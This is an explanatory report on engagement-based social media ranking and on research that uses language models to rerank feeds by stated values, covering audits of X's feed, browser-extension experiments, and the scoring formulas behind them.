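# Reranking social media feeds by stated values with language models, and how well it works

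## Engagement ranking, stated values and how effects are measured

A social media feed is the list of posts a person sees on opening an app such as Facebook, Reddit or X (formerly Twitter). There are more posts than anyone could read, so software decides which come first. Most large platforms rely mainly on engagement ranking, which predicts how likely each user is to click, like, reply, share or keep watching, and puts the posts most likely to get these responses on top. Since 2023 researchers have also tried ordering posts by scores from a language model, the technology behind AI chatbots. The model scores each post for a quality such as honesty, compassion or hostility toward the other political party. Experiments can test whether this serves people better or makes them less hostile to one another. It is harder to settle by experiment which qualities should count, because somebody has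 to choose them.

### How a feed is built

Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, a public explanation updated in June 2026, describes the usual steps in ranking a feed. The system gathers posts shared by a user's friends, followed pages and groups, excluding those flagged for breaking Facebook's rules. It uses signals about each post, such as who wrote it and how the user responded to that person's earlier posts, and a lightweight model cuts the pool to about 500. Other models predict how the user will react to the remaining posts, and the system then orders them by a relevance score.

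The pool of candidate posts is called the inventory. X uses a similar inventory. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026), which traces the code the company released in 2025, describes about 1,700 posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from accounts they don't follow.

Sorting requires a single number per post, and the predictions come as several. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, give X's way of combining them, a weighted sum:

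S = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₖpₖ

Each p is the predicted probability of one kind of reaction, and each w is how much that reaction counts. In the code X published in 2023, a reply counted 13.5, a repost 1 and a like 0.5. A post with a 10% chance of a like, a 2% chance of a repost and a 1% chance of a reply scores 0.05 + 0.02 + 0.135, or 0.205. A second post, with chances of 30%, 3% and 0.1%, scores about 0.194 and ranks just below it. In August 2026 X published new weights that cut the value of a reply to 5. With the other two weights held fixed, the first post drops to 0.12 and the second to 0.185, so they swap places even though the predicted probabilities are the same. Li and Gao rightly distinguish predicting reactions, which is forecasting, from setting the weights, which is a judgement the platform makes.

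Platforms rank posts by people's reactions partly because each post gets immediate feedback in the form of a click or the lack of one, according to Arvind Narayanan's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023). A company may also want loyal users or a healthier public debate, but neither goal helps much in deciding which post to show one person at one moment. Ranking by reactions has a commercial benefit too. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), based on a workshop with staff from seven platforms, reports that people return more to feeds ranked by predicted engagement than to chronological feeds.

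"Engagement ranking" is shorthand for ranking mainly by engagement, since no big platform ranks on engagement alone. Meta also asks some users whether a post was "worth your time", predicts how others would answer, and ranks posts lower if its systems classify them as problematic.

### Reordering, removing and adding posts

Reranking means changing the order of posts that a platform has already selected, without necessarily removing any. Researchers can do this without the platform's help. In *Reranking Social Media Feeds*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) explain how to use a browser extension, an add-on program that intercepts the feed and rearranges it before it appears on screen. A researcher might move every hostile post down 100 places, where someone who keeps scrolling will still find it, or, in the extreme case, remove it entirely.

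That difference matters to people who object to platforms deleting speech, but it is smaller than it sounds. Someone who stops after 50 posts won't see a post at position 130, just as if it had been deleted. Instagram has said that in 2016, before it began ranking, its users missed 70% of the posts in their feeds.

Moving posts up is harder than moving them down, because the extension can rerank only the posts the platform sends, which have already been filtered for engagement. If that filter removed thoughtful posts, reranking can't restore them, so such an experiment may understate what a platform could achieve with its full inventory. Researchers can get around this limit by adding posts. They can write new ones (which then need working like and share buttons), monitor chosen accounts for suitable material, or copy posts from someone else's feed, where the context was different. They can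 also edit a post's wording. Each of these methods changes what people read, not just the order, so the results don't necessarily apply to reranking alone.

A chronological feed drops the forecasts and shows the newest posts first. Facebook offers one under the name "Following", and the European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to offer at least one option that does not rely on profiling the user. Narayanan argues that chronological order is not the neutral baseline it is sometimes taken to be, because it is also an algorithm, though a simple one, and accounts with a wide reach keep their advantage under it. It is also a limited comparison for testing values, because it removes engagement from the ranking without adding any chosen quality.

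### What people click and what they say they want

Ranking by behaviour relies on revealed preference, the idea from economics that people's choices show what they want. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) disputes this idea with the example of a party guest who empties a bowl of potato chips without thinking. The host concludes that the guest loves chips and refills the bowl, while the guest is hoping that someone will take it away.

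They model this as two selves. If an item hooks the impulsive self, the user automatically moves on to the next one. Otherwise, the reflective self decides whether to leave. The reflective self wants a limited number of items and gets no benefit from any beyond that.

In an invented example, the reflective self wants ten items on average, each worth 1.5 units, and viewing any item takes time that would be worth 1 unit elsewhere. If each item has a 50% chance of hooking the impulsive self, the user overstays by one item on average, so the session lasts 11 items and the net benefit is 15 − 11 = 4. If the chance rises to 90%, the user overstays by nine items. The session grows to 19 items, which the company records as higher engagement, but the net benefit falls to 15 − 19 = −4. A user who foresaw this would stop opening the app. The platform in this model wants its users to be happy but mistakes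 longer sessions for a sign that they are.

A platform can ask people what they prefer instead of inferring it from engagement. Stated preferences are what people report on reflection, for instance in a survey. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023) contrasts them with choices that people make automatically. "Stated values" is a slightly broader term for the qualities that people, or a feed's designers, say the feed should promote.

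People's stated preferences aren't necessarily their true ones. Kleinberg and colleagues' model assumes that the reflective self's wishes are the person's actual preferences, but people give flattering answers in surveys. They may also hold a value without wanting to read about it all day, a possibility that Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2026) raise about their own method in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*. Much clicking is also consistent with what people want on reflection, just as Kleinberg and colleagues' guest would be happy to see the host refill a bowl of salad.

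### What language models changed

Platforms scored posts for quality long before chatbots, but each quality, such as clickbait or compassion, needed its own classifier, a model that labels posts. Building one typically meant paying people to label examples and training a model on those labels. Platforms could survey users about any quality, but surveys reached only a small fraction of users and posts.

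A language model can classify posts using a written definition. Kolluri, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Alexandria*, took the definition of "Caring for Others" from a study of the Chinese platform Weibo, where it concerned posts by tourism marketing organisations. They reduced it to users expressing concern for others' health and happiness, and put that sentence into the model's instructions to make a classifier. Changing the sentence produces a different classifier with no new training. Value-based ranking then orders posts by how strongly they express the chosen qualities.

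Companies are also putting language models into their feeds. X's 2025 code uses its own model, Grok, in moderation, annotation and ranking, and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has said that the company is merging language models with its recommendation systems. This is easy to confuse with value-based ranking, but whether a ranking is value-based depends on what it sorts for, and a language model can also help to predict clicks.

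The idea comes in two forms. In one, designers choose a social goal, such as less animosity between parties, and build a feed to serve it. Researchers have tried this on live feeds, for ten days on X and for six months across Facebook, X and Reddit. Users don't have to have asked for the goal, and the feed succeeds if their attitudes or behaviour move in the intended direction.

In the other form, users choose what their feed favors. Alexandria is a browser extension with a library of 78 values that people can turn up or down on X. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues give users sliders, from −1 (show me less) to 1 (show me more), for 19 basic human values. *Improving social media for democratic discourse* (2026) proposes letting people type what they want in ordinary language instead, with a log where they can revise old instructions. Meta already offers a similar feature on Threads, its text-based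 network. Users can post a request for more or less of something, and their feed adjusts for three days (*Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature*, 2026). Meta's examples are podcasts and basketball games, so users are choosing topics more than values.

A user-chosen feed succeeds if people can recognise what they asked for in it, or prefer it to what they had. Evidence that a user-chosen feed works is weak evidence that a designer-chosen one does, and vice versa. Someone could be delighted with a feed full of tradition or tolerance and still feel as cold toward the other party as before. Even when users choose, designers decide which values are on offer. Kolluri and colleagues, for example, left out "Diversity of Content" because no single post can display it.

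### How researchers measure an effect

The most common social goal is to reduce affective polarization, which is dislike of people in the opposing party, as distinct from disagreement about policy. Two neighbours can disagree about taxes and still like each other.

Researchers usually measure affective polarization with a feeling thermometer, a survey question that asks how a person feels about a group on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Some studies report warmth toward the other party, and others report the gap between a person's ratings of the two parties. The gap needs more careful interpretation because it also narrows when people cool toward their own party.

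To test whether a feed changed participants' ratings, researchers randomly assign each person to the new feed or the old one. If people chose for themselves, calmer people might choose the calmer feed, and the effect of their temperament would look like an effect of the feed. With enough participants, random assignment makes the two groups alike on average in everything except the feed.

Suppose 1,000 people take part in a study. Half see a reranked feed, and the other half, the control group, see the usual one. At the end, the first group rates the other party at 32 degrees on average and the control group rates it at 30, so the effect is 2 degrees. Whether that is large depends on how much individual ratings vary. The standard deviation measures how far a typical rating lies from the average. If it is 20 degrees, the effect is 2 ÷ 20, or 0.1 standard deviations. That would move someone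 from the middle of the control group to about its 54th percentile, which most people would call a small change. Dividing by the standard deviation also lets researchers compare effects on a thermometer with effects on other scales, such as a seven-point question about anger.

A different 1,000 people would have produced a somewhat different number. A 95% confidence interval expresses that uncertainty as a range, calculated by a method that would capture the true effect in 95 out of 100 repeated experiments. In the example, it runs from about −0.5 to 4.5 degrees. That range includes both zero and 4, so the experiment cannot rule out that the feed had no effect or that it had a 4-degree effect. People often misread such a result, reported as "no significant effect", as proof of no effect. With 4,000 people and the same 2-degree difference, the interval would shrink to roughly 0.8 to 3.2, which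 excludes zero.

Researchers can also mistake chance results for real effects. If a feed has no effect and an experiment measures 20 separate outcomes, on average one will have a 95% confidence interval that excludes zero by chance. Researchers usually guard against this by preregistering the study, which means publicly filing their hypotheses, outcomes and planned analysis before they see the data. Readers can then tell a predicted result from a lucky find.

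Randomized feed experiments compare people whose feeds changed with people whose feeds did not, so they measure how a new order affects individual readers while the people writing the posts carry on as before. If a whole platform stopped rewarding outrage, writers might produce less of it, and even users who never changed a setting would see different posts. Piccardi and colleagues acknowledge that browser-extension experiments cannot capture this.

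## Audits of whether current feeds match what users say they value

Before testing a new ranking, researchers can audit the current one to check whether it has the fault they want to fix. They record what the platform shows people, without changing the feed, and compare it with what those people say they value or want to see. Researchers have audited X by comparing feeds with people's general values, such as tradition or caring, and by asking people about individual posts. They found a mismatch with both methods, though it was more limited than some press coverage suggested.

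### A values survey and 715 feeds

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, recruited 715 active X users in the United States in September and October 2024, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. Participants answered a survey about the 19 basic values in the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory and installed a browser extension that copied their "Following" feed, which holds posts from accounts they follow, and their "For You" feed, which X ranks. A language model then scored how strongly each post expressed each value.

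The team took the posts in each person's Following feed and checked which ones X promoted into For You. If posts about tradition were more likely to be promoted than other posts, X was amplifying tradition. Every post in this comparison came from an account the person already followed, so their choice of accounts cannot explain the result.

Epstein and colleagues found that posts about following rules, keeping society safe and upholding tradition got the biggest boost, while posts about caring, being dependable, concern for people far away and protecting nature became less prominent. This fits only loosely with Jahanbakhsh and colleagues' study of value sliders, which found that engagement feeds favored individualist values. Epstein and colleagues also found that individualist values were amplified more overall, but rules, safety and tradition count as collectivist in Schwartz's scheme.

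To compare a feed with a person, the team used a Spearman rank correlation, which measures how well two orderings agree:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of values and d is the gap between a value's two ranks. Suppose someone ranks four values in the order caring, nature, tradition, security, and the feed boosts security most, then tradition, caring and nature. The gaps are 2, 2, 1 and 3, their squares add up to 18, and ρ is 1 − 108/60, or −0.8. Identical orders give 1, reversed orders give −1, and unrelated orders give about 0.

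The accounts people followed matched their values fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.302. For amplification, the average correlation was small but clearly negative, at −0.150 (95% confidence interval −0.169 to −0.132). This means roughly that the feed would order any two of the 19 values the same way the person did about 45% of the time, compared with 50% for a feed unrelated to their values. The accounts they followed would match their order about 60% of the time.

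The table gives the average correlation with participants' own values that Epstein and colleagues report. There is also a gap between the parties, which this average does not show.

| What the team compared with participants' values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Values X amplified, main study | −0.229 | −0.041 |
| Values X amplified, replication | −0.199 | 0.037 |
| Values participants thought X amplified | 0.031 | 0.162 |
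| Posts participants reposted | 0.408 | 0.284 |
| Posts participants liked | 0.254 | 0.222 |
| Posts participants replied to | −0.070 | 0.056 |

The preregistered replication again found a negative correlation for Democrats and a significant gap between the parties, but the correlation for Republicans changed sign. Both Republican correlations are close to zero, so they give little support to the claim that X's ranking works against Republicans' values. The finding for Democrats is better supported. Members of both parties thought the feed was closer to their values than it was.

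The analysis estimates one amplification figure per value across participants, so it describes a general tilt in X's ranking. It doesn't show that X works out what each person believes and serves them the opposite. If most people rank caring highly, and the ranking demotes posts about caring in everyone's feed, the average correlation comes out negative without any personal targeting. The same tilt would produce a worse correlation for Democrats if they cared less than Republicans about tradition and security.

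People may also hold a value without wanting to read about it, a problem Jahanbakhsh and colleagues raised about their own sliders. Someone who values caring most can still use X for football and election news.

### How replies could pull a feed off course

Participants mostly liked and reposted posts that fitted their values, but Epstein and colleagues suggest that replies could explain why a system trained on their behaviour would promote other posts. After a user argues with a post they object to, the ranking model predicts a higher chance that they will reply to similar posts. Predicted replies count heavily in the ranking, so similar posts move up the feed, where the user may argue again. Democrats replied slightly more often to posts that clashed with their values, so this loop would pull their feeds away from those values. Republicans replied slightly more often to posts that fitted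 theirs, so the pull would be weaker or absent.

The loop is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it. The team had value scores for 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people. Replies made up only 6.8% of engagement, which would mean about 65 replies across both parties. That is very little data for concluding that Democrats and Republicans reply differently.

The weight is also uncertain. Epstein and colleagues cite a figure of up to 27 times the weight of a like, but that figure comes from the 2023 weights, and they collected their feeds in autumn 2024. Narayanan pointed out in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us* that platforms change these weights often. Twitter had already updated its file once by the time he wrote.

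*A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk-through of the code that X published in August 2026, explains that the weights apply to predicted probabilities, so rare actions need large weights to affect the score at all. A weight ratio of 27 therefore doesn't mean that one reply counts as much as 27 likes. Suppose a user is 12 times as likely to like a post as to reply to it. With the 2023 ratio of 27, predicted replies would add a little over twice as much to the average score as predicted likes, so replies could well have dominated. With the August 2026 ratio of 10, they would add slightly less than likes.

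Some accounts of the study go further than the paper. In Fast Company Middle East's *Why social media algorithms feed you posts you dislike*, Epstein and colleagues called the weighting of replies the "smoking gun", but in the paper they describe their findings as consistent with the reply loop and call for a causal test with more data. According to Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with, but the paper's data on likes and reposts suggest the opposite.

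Such a test would randomly assign some users to a feed with a lower reply weight, change nothing else, and check whether the amplified values moved closer to their own. The audit did not alter anyone's feed, so it cannot separate the loop from other explanations. The paper reports that, across the platform, the posts with the most likes, reposts and replies expressed values closer to Republicans' than to Democrats'. A ranker that favored generally popular posts could therefore produce the partisan gap even if nobody argued in the replies. The ranking may also respond to something correlated with a value, such as a post's topic. Posts about public safety may often be about crime or politics, and X may promote them for that reason. Epstein told 404 Media, in *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), that the gap might reflect more right-wing content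 on X or a difference in how partisans react, and declined to guess which.

Some of the best support for the loop comes from Nikita Bier, X's former head of product. Responding to the study in August 2026, he confirmed that angry replies had been causing people to see more ragebait, meaning posts designed to provoke. Bier called the reply predictor the largest contributor to the problem, 404 Media reported. X had since given it a "15x boost" for friends' posts, which Bier credited with cutting ragebait by an order of magnitude.

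This is an executive's post, not a published experiment, and ragebait is not the same as a clash of values. The change in the published code is also smaller than "15x" implies. It adds 15 to the base reply weight of 5, raising it to 20, four times the usual weight, and it applies only to original posts between people who follow each other. Still, Bier had no obvious reason to volunteer that the company's own ranking rewarded anger.

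### Asking people about each post

Smitha Milli, Micah Carroll and colleagues asked people about the posts themselves, so they did not have to infer reading tastes from general values. The journal version of their audit, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, appeared in 2025, but they collected the data from 11 to 27 February 2023, when X was still called Twitter.

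The researchers recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States. A browser extension collected the first ten posts that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown each person, and hid them behind an overlay so that nobody saw them early. At the same time, it fetched the ten newest posts from the accounts that person followed. Participants then saw all of the roughly 20 posts, shuffled, and rated the emotions in each post and the emotions it made them feel. For political posts, they also rated how far left or right the post was, whether its author was hostile to the other side, and whether reading it made them feel better or worse about each side.

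Every participant judged both sets, so differences between people can't explain the results. The audit therefore provides stronger causal evidence than Epstein and colleagues' correlations, at least about what the ranking showed people. It can't identify which part of the ranking was responsible.

Engagement ranking selected angrier and more partisan posts. Of the political posts it chose, 62% expressed anger and 46% expressed hostility to the other side, compared with 52% and 38% in the chronological set. After reading the posts it chose, users felt 0.17 standard deviations worse about the opposing side and 0.08 better about their own. Both left-leaning and right-leaning users felt worse about the other side. These were immediate reactions to single posts and may not last.

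The team had expected the engagement feed to leave readers happier and calmer, reasoning that a platform keeps whatever brings people back. Readers did report more happiness, but also more anger, sadness and anxiety.

Participants in the audit also rated whether they wanted to see posts like these when they used Twitter. They rated the engagement feed slightly higher than the chronological one overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but 0.18 lower for political posts. The case against engagement ranking here is therefore mostly about political posts. Participants slightly preferred its choice of other posts, and in Twitter's own experiments, users had spent more time on the engagement feed.

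To check the judgements about the posts, Milli and colleagues had GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, label the posts too, and they found the same pattern. Their sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users in a national survey (56% Democrats, compared with 43%). People don't normally answer a questionnaire about each post they read, and doing so 20 times may have tired some participants.

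### Ranking by what people said they wanted

Milli and colleagues then used the same answers to simulate a different feed. They gave each post 1 point if the person wanted to see posts like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they didn't, and kept the ten highest-scoring posts out of about 20, breaking ties at random. The simulated feed had less anger, partisanship and hostility between the parties than the engagement feed.

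The feed simulated from stated preferences was less partisan almost entirely because it had fewer posts from the other side. It was less hostile mainly because it had fewer attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side were about as common as in the engagement feed. The team also found no significant difference between the two feeds in how the posts made readers feel about either party.

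Ranking by stated preference can create an echo chamber, because a feed can please its reader by removing posts from people who disagree. The engagement feed showed a larger share of posts from the other side than the chronological feed did (16% of political posts versus 11%), although many of them probably appeared because they made people angry.

Ranking by stated preferences may favor people's own group only when the groups are political. Milli and colleagues contrast their result with earlier work on Facebook by Agan and colleagues, where the groups were racial or religious and ranking by stated preferences reduced people's exposure to their own group. People may endorse a preference for their own party on reflection, so it may not be just a reflex that engagement ranking exploits.

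It may also come from asking about posts one at a time. Young adults in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) judged their news feeds as a whole, and weighed the diversity and balance of perspectives across them. A person who wants some good arguments from the other side can't express that by answering yes or no to 20 separate posts, especially if the arguments in those posts are bad. Civil arguments may have been scarce, since Twitter's engagement ranking had picked about half of the pool.

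With only three possible answers, many posts tied, so the team also tried breaking ties by ranking posts with less hostility between the parties higher, instead of ordering them at random. This greatly reduced hostile content without increasing exposure to the user's own side. It didn't change the feed's total stated-preference score, because the swapped posts had equal scores. However, it means that someone other than the user has decided that hostility is bad, though only for posts the user rated equally.

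This analysis was exploratory and used posts people had already rated; nobody scrolled through the resulting feed. It is still a serious reason to doubt that asking people what they want will make politics gentler. The concern applies less directly to feeds that rank by general values, since people in different parties can share values such as tradition or caring. But Epstein raised the same worry with 404 Media, calling a feed that shows people only their own values "a very scary and dark reality".

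### What has changed on X since

Neither audit describes the feed X runs today. In April 2023, Twitter's ranking predicted 10 kinds of engagement. The code X published in August 2026 predicts about 60, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*. X had also released code in January 2026 for what its owner, Elon Musk, called the "new" algorithm, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). Musk announced two more changes in October, according to Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm*.

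The treatment of replies is still changing. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a December 2026 thread, Mick, a user who goes through each code release, describes a new rule that gives posts no credit for predicted replies if they are labelled as fishing for replies. Mick couldn't confirm that the rule was live because one switch is missing from the public code. Even if it is live, posts that start arguments without fishing for replies could still get that credit.

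To find out whether the mismatch has survived the changes, researchers would have to recruit people and record their feeds again. Reading the code X released isn't enough. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, called that code "redacted" in Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026), and the public weights don't show which posts a given person will see.

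## How language models score posts and reorder a feed

To change a feed rather than just audit it, researchers working without the platform's help have to intercept posts between the company's servers and the user's screen, score them, and reorder them within a few seconds. Most projects do this in much the same way, but they differ more in how they turn a model's ratings into a place in the feed. Two rules that both seem sensible can put the same posts in quite different orders.

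### From the server to the screen

When someone opens the "For You" feed on X in a desktop browser, the page requests posts from X's servers and receives a batch with each post's text, author and links. A browser extension can take over the code that receives this batch, hold the posts back while it sends them to the researchers' server, and then give the page a reordered batch. The page displays the posts as if they had come straight from X. Piccardi and colleagues suggest this method over rearranging posts already on the page, partly because the same code can record likes and reposts. Phone apps generally block such changes, so the method works only for people who use social media on a computer.

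Suppose someone posts: "Their voters are liars. I wouldn't have one in my house, we should never make deals with them, and their jobs figures are fake." *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) describes how a server handled such posts in a ten-day experiment on X. The post would have arrived in a batch of 35, including five ads. The server extracted the text of each post and added the title and description of any linked article. A small, fast model, trained on posts labelled by GPT-4, then took about half a second to pick out the political posts. To save time and money, the server sent only those to GPT-3.5, a larger language model. The server read only text, so a hostile message inside an image would have gone undetected.

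The team used GPT-3.5 to check posts for eight hostile or antidemocratic features. Each request contained the definition of one feature and up to ten posts. For partisan animosity, the definition was "dislike for opposing partisans", and the model had to answer yes or no for each post. The server sent the requests in parallel. If an answer took longer than eight seconds, the server recorded the feature as absent, so a slow connection could make a hostile post look milder than it was.

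The process added about three seconds when a participant first opened the feed, while X's usual loading circle turned. Later batches loaded in the background as the participant read. The control group waited just as long, because the server scored their posts too and then returned them in the original order. Without this matching delay, any difference between the groups might have come from a slower website. Fewer than 3% of participants mentioned a slowdown.

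Alexandria, the extension with a library of values, works with a larger pool of about 70 posts, which Kolluri and colleagues had it collect by silently scrolling through the For You feed. It then sends each post, including any images, to GPT-4o-mini with definitions of all the values the user has switched on. The whole process takes five to ten seconds, much of it spent waiting for X to supply enough posts, and repeats whenever the user scrolls on for more or changes a value. Piccardi and colleagues cite research suggesting that people often give up or switch tasks after about ten seconds. Someone who installed Alexandria to control their feed might put up with the wait, but such a delay would be risky in an experiment that needs people to use X as they normally do.

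*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested ranking programs on Facebook, X and Reddit in a six-month experiment. The programs had half a second to rank posts, and users on most platforms waited one to two seconds in total. A browser extension collected up to 50 posts on X and Reddit. Facebook supplies posts in groups of five, so there the extension fetched ten to show first and another 35 in the background. Half a second leaves little time to query a large model, so one ranker scored posts in advance.

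### Counting hostile features

The eight features in the ten-day experiment go by the name AAPA, for antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity:

- dislike of the other party's supporters
- support for undemocratic practices
- support for partisan violence
- support for undemocratic candidates
- opposition to cooperation between the parties
- distrust of people in general
- unwillingness to have contact with the other party's supporters
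- skepticism toward facts that favor the other side

A post's score is the number of features the model finds in it. Piccardi and colleagues move down only posts that score four or more. The invented post above expresses dislike, refuses contact, rejects cooperation and dismisses an inconvenient fact, so it scores four and moves down.

The number of places a post dropped was its position times its score times ten. A post in third place with a score of 4 dropped 120 places. Half of the participants viewed 94 posts a day or fewer, so many of them would not have reached it that day. The server kept demoted posts and showed them to anyone who scrolled far enough in one session. A post's starting position can affect the drop more than its hostility does. A post in first place with the maximum score of 8 drops 80 places, while one in tenth place with a score of 4 drops 400.

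A threshold makes the rule easy to explain, but counting gives every feature the same importance, so general distrust of people adds as much to the score as support for violence. Piccardi and colleagues found that support for undemocratic practices, candidates and violence tended to appear together. A post endorsing violence against the other party would probably show those three features and also express dislike, which would bring it to the threshold of four. A calm argument for closing polling stations in the other party's strongholds might show only one or two features and keep its place in the feed, though it arguably does more damage to democracy than an insult.

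### Adding up ratings and weights

Alexandria has no threshold. It gives every post a score and sorts the whole pool from highest to lowest:

s = r₁w₁ + r₂w₂ + … + rₖwₖ

Each r is the model's rating of how strongly the post reflects one value, with 0 for not at all or unclear, 1 for weakly, and 2 for strongly. Each w is the weight the user has given that value, from −1 (push down) to 1 (push up). The formula has the same form as X's engagement formula, but it uses ratings of the post instead of predicted reactions, and the user sets the weights.

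Suppose a user gives "Honest" a weight of 1, "Cheerful" 0.5 and "Spam" −1. Post A is a frank account of losing a job, post B is a sincere and mildly funny story, and post C is a jolly message that looks a little like an advert. The last two columns show their scores with these weights and then with "Honest" lowered to 0.25.

| Post | Honest | Cheerful | Spam | Score, Honest at 1 | Score, Honest at 0.25 |
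|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0.5 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| C | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The change reorders the feed from A, B, C to B, A, C, although the posts and the model's ratings stay the same. Post A scores twice the honesty weight, and post B scores the honesty weight plus the cheerfulness weight, so A ranks above B only while honesty has the larger weight. If the user then raised the spam weight to −0.1, post C would score 0.9 and move from last to first. The order depends only on the ratios between the weights, so halving all of them would not affect it.

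The sum also favors posts that touch on many values. In one test, participants given the full library weighted about half of its values on average. Someone who turns up "Wisdom", "Knowledgeable People" and "Adding factual information" may think of this as one request, but a well-informed post can score points for all three.

When a user turns on only one value, each post gets one of three possible scores, so at least 24 of 70 posts must share the same score. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, who built the sliders for 19 basic values, leave tied posts in X's original order. Engagement ranking can therefore still decide much of what comes first when users set few weights.

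A post that goes against a value also gets the same 0 as a post unrelated to it. A cruel post and a post about a football result both get 0 for "Care, compassion, empathy", so turning that value up won't move the cruel post below the football one. The user would have to find a separate value for abusive content and turn it down.

### How Alexandria's library came to 78 values

Kolluri and colleagues began with 145 values from six published lists. Three came from psychology and cross-cultural research: Milton Rokeach's value survey, Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of needs and Geert Hofstede's dimensions of culture. The others covered recommendation systems, communities on Reddit, and the Chinese platform Weibo. (A table in the paper adds up to 146, apparently because it credits the recommendation list with 31 values and the main text credits it with 30.)

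Two members of the team independently checked whether each value described the content of a post, whether a reader could recognize it in a single post, and whether people would broadly agree about it. "Control over your recommender" failed because it describes a platform, and "Personal Preferences" failed because it means something different for each user. This left 111 values. The Reddit list shrank most, from 29 values to 9, because many of them describe groups rather than individual posts, such as the size of a community.

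To find duplicates, the team collected about 480 posts from each of 100 users' feeds and had the model rate them for all 111 values. When the ratings for two values had a correlation of at least 0.6, the team kept the first and dropped the second. For example, it kept "Cheerful" and dropped "Happiness". This reduced the library to 78 values, and fewer than 3% of the posts reflected none of them.

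The order of the list affects which values the procedure keeps. Suppose B overlaps with both A and C, but A and C don't overlap with each other. If the procedure starts with A, it drops B and keeps C, but if it starts with B, it drops both A and C. The team acknowledges that the cutoff is a compromise, since a lower one would give users fewer sliders to search through but would merge values that some people consider distinct.

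Some of the definitions needed another edit. "Spam, Reposts, Bots" is defined as "Commenting on the presence of unwanted or automated content," which, read literally, fits a complaint about bots better than a post by a bot. The model also receives the value's name, which may be enough to correct this. The paper lists "Accuracy (factuality)" as dropped because checking it requires outside facts, which is a good reason, but the value is still in the final library. "Honest" has a similar limit, because a model given only the post can judge whether it sounds sincere but often can't check whether it is true.

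### Values that conflict

Alexandria's library lists values without indicating that turning up one might work against another. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues chose Schwartz's 19 values because his theory describes those conflicts. It arranges the values in a circle, where neighbours share a motivation and opposites tend to clash. Caring and tolerance are opposite achievement and power, and novelty and independent thought are opposite tradition and security.

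The model rates each post from 0 to 6 on all 19 values in a single prompt, which includes the definitions and two examples rated by the researchers. The post's score is again the sum of its ratings, weighted by the user's settings. Suppose one user sets caring and its neighbours to 1 and the opposite values to −1, while another user does the reverse. A post rated 6 for caring and 0 for every other value scores 6 for the first user and −6 for the second, so it goes near the top of the first user's feed and near the bottom of the second's.

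The weights also determine how much of one value makes up for a lack of another. If tradition has a weight of 1 and personal security 0.25, one post's security rating must be four times as high as another's tradition rating for the two to rank equally. The team considered a strict order of priorities instead, in which the user's top value always takes precedence. If that value were caring, a post with a trace of it would outrank any post with none, regardless of their other ratings. The team rejected this approach because Schwartz argues that trade-offs across all the values describe a person better than the top value alone.

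But the formula doesn't include the circle's conflicts between values, so a user can set both caring and power to 1, and the feed will then favor posts that express either one. The conflict affects the ranking only if the user sets opposing weights, and even then the two scores can cancel out. For someone with caring at 1 and achievement at −1, a post about a nurse winning an award might get 5 for each value and score 0, the same as a weather forecast that expresses neither. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues acknowledge that a linear sum can't express preferences that depend on a combination of values, such as wanting to see achievement only when it helps other people.

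### Perspective's trained classifiers

Two of the rankers that Stray and colleagues tested used Perspective, a service from Google's Jigsaw unit that many websites use to detect toxic comments. Jigsaw had added experimental "bridging attributes", which identify features of constructive conversation. One is curiosity, which means trying to clarify something or asking follow-up questions to understand another person or idea.

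Perspective's bridging classifiers learned from examples, whereas a prompted model is given a written definition. Jigsaw further trained PaLM 2, an existing Google language model, on about 12,000 comments that people had rated. The compassion scores therefore depend on what those raters recognized as compassion in comments from places such as Reddit, Wikipedia and *The New York Times*. Adding an attribute requires collecting new ratings and training again. However, a specialized classifier can be fast enough to score posts and comments as people load them.

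The simpler ranker averages six attributes: reasoning, personal stories, affinity, compassion, respect and curiosity. The other starts from the same average and subtracts two penalties:

score = bridging − ½ persuasion − ½ toxicity

"Persuasion" here covers fearmongering, stereotyping and a group of three attributes: scapegoating, moral outrage and alienation. The scores for those three were strongly correlated, so they share one weight, which keeps an outraged post from being penalized three times for much the same thing. "Toxicity" averages the scores for toxicity, insults, identity attacks and threats. Nuance, another bridging attribute, has no weight in either ranker, although the paper mentions it when describing what the second ranker promoted.

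In a made-up example, a passionate personal story scores 0.6 for bridging, 0.4 for persuasion and 0.2 for toxicity, while a polite but duller post scores 0.4, 0.1 and 0. The simpler ranker puts the story first. The penalties lower the story's score to 0.3 and the polite post's to 0.35, so the polite post ranks first instead.

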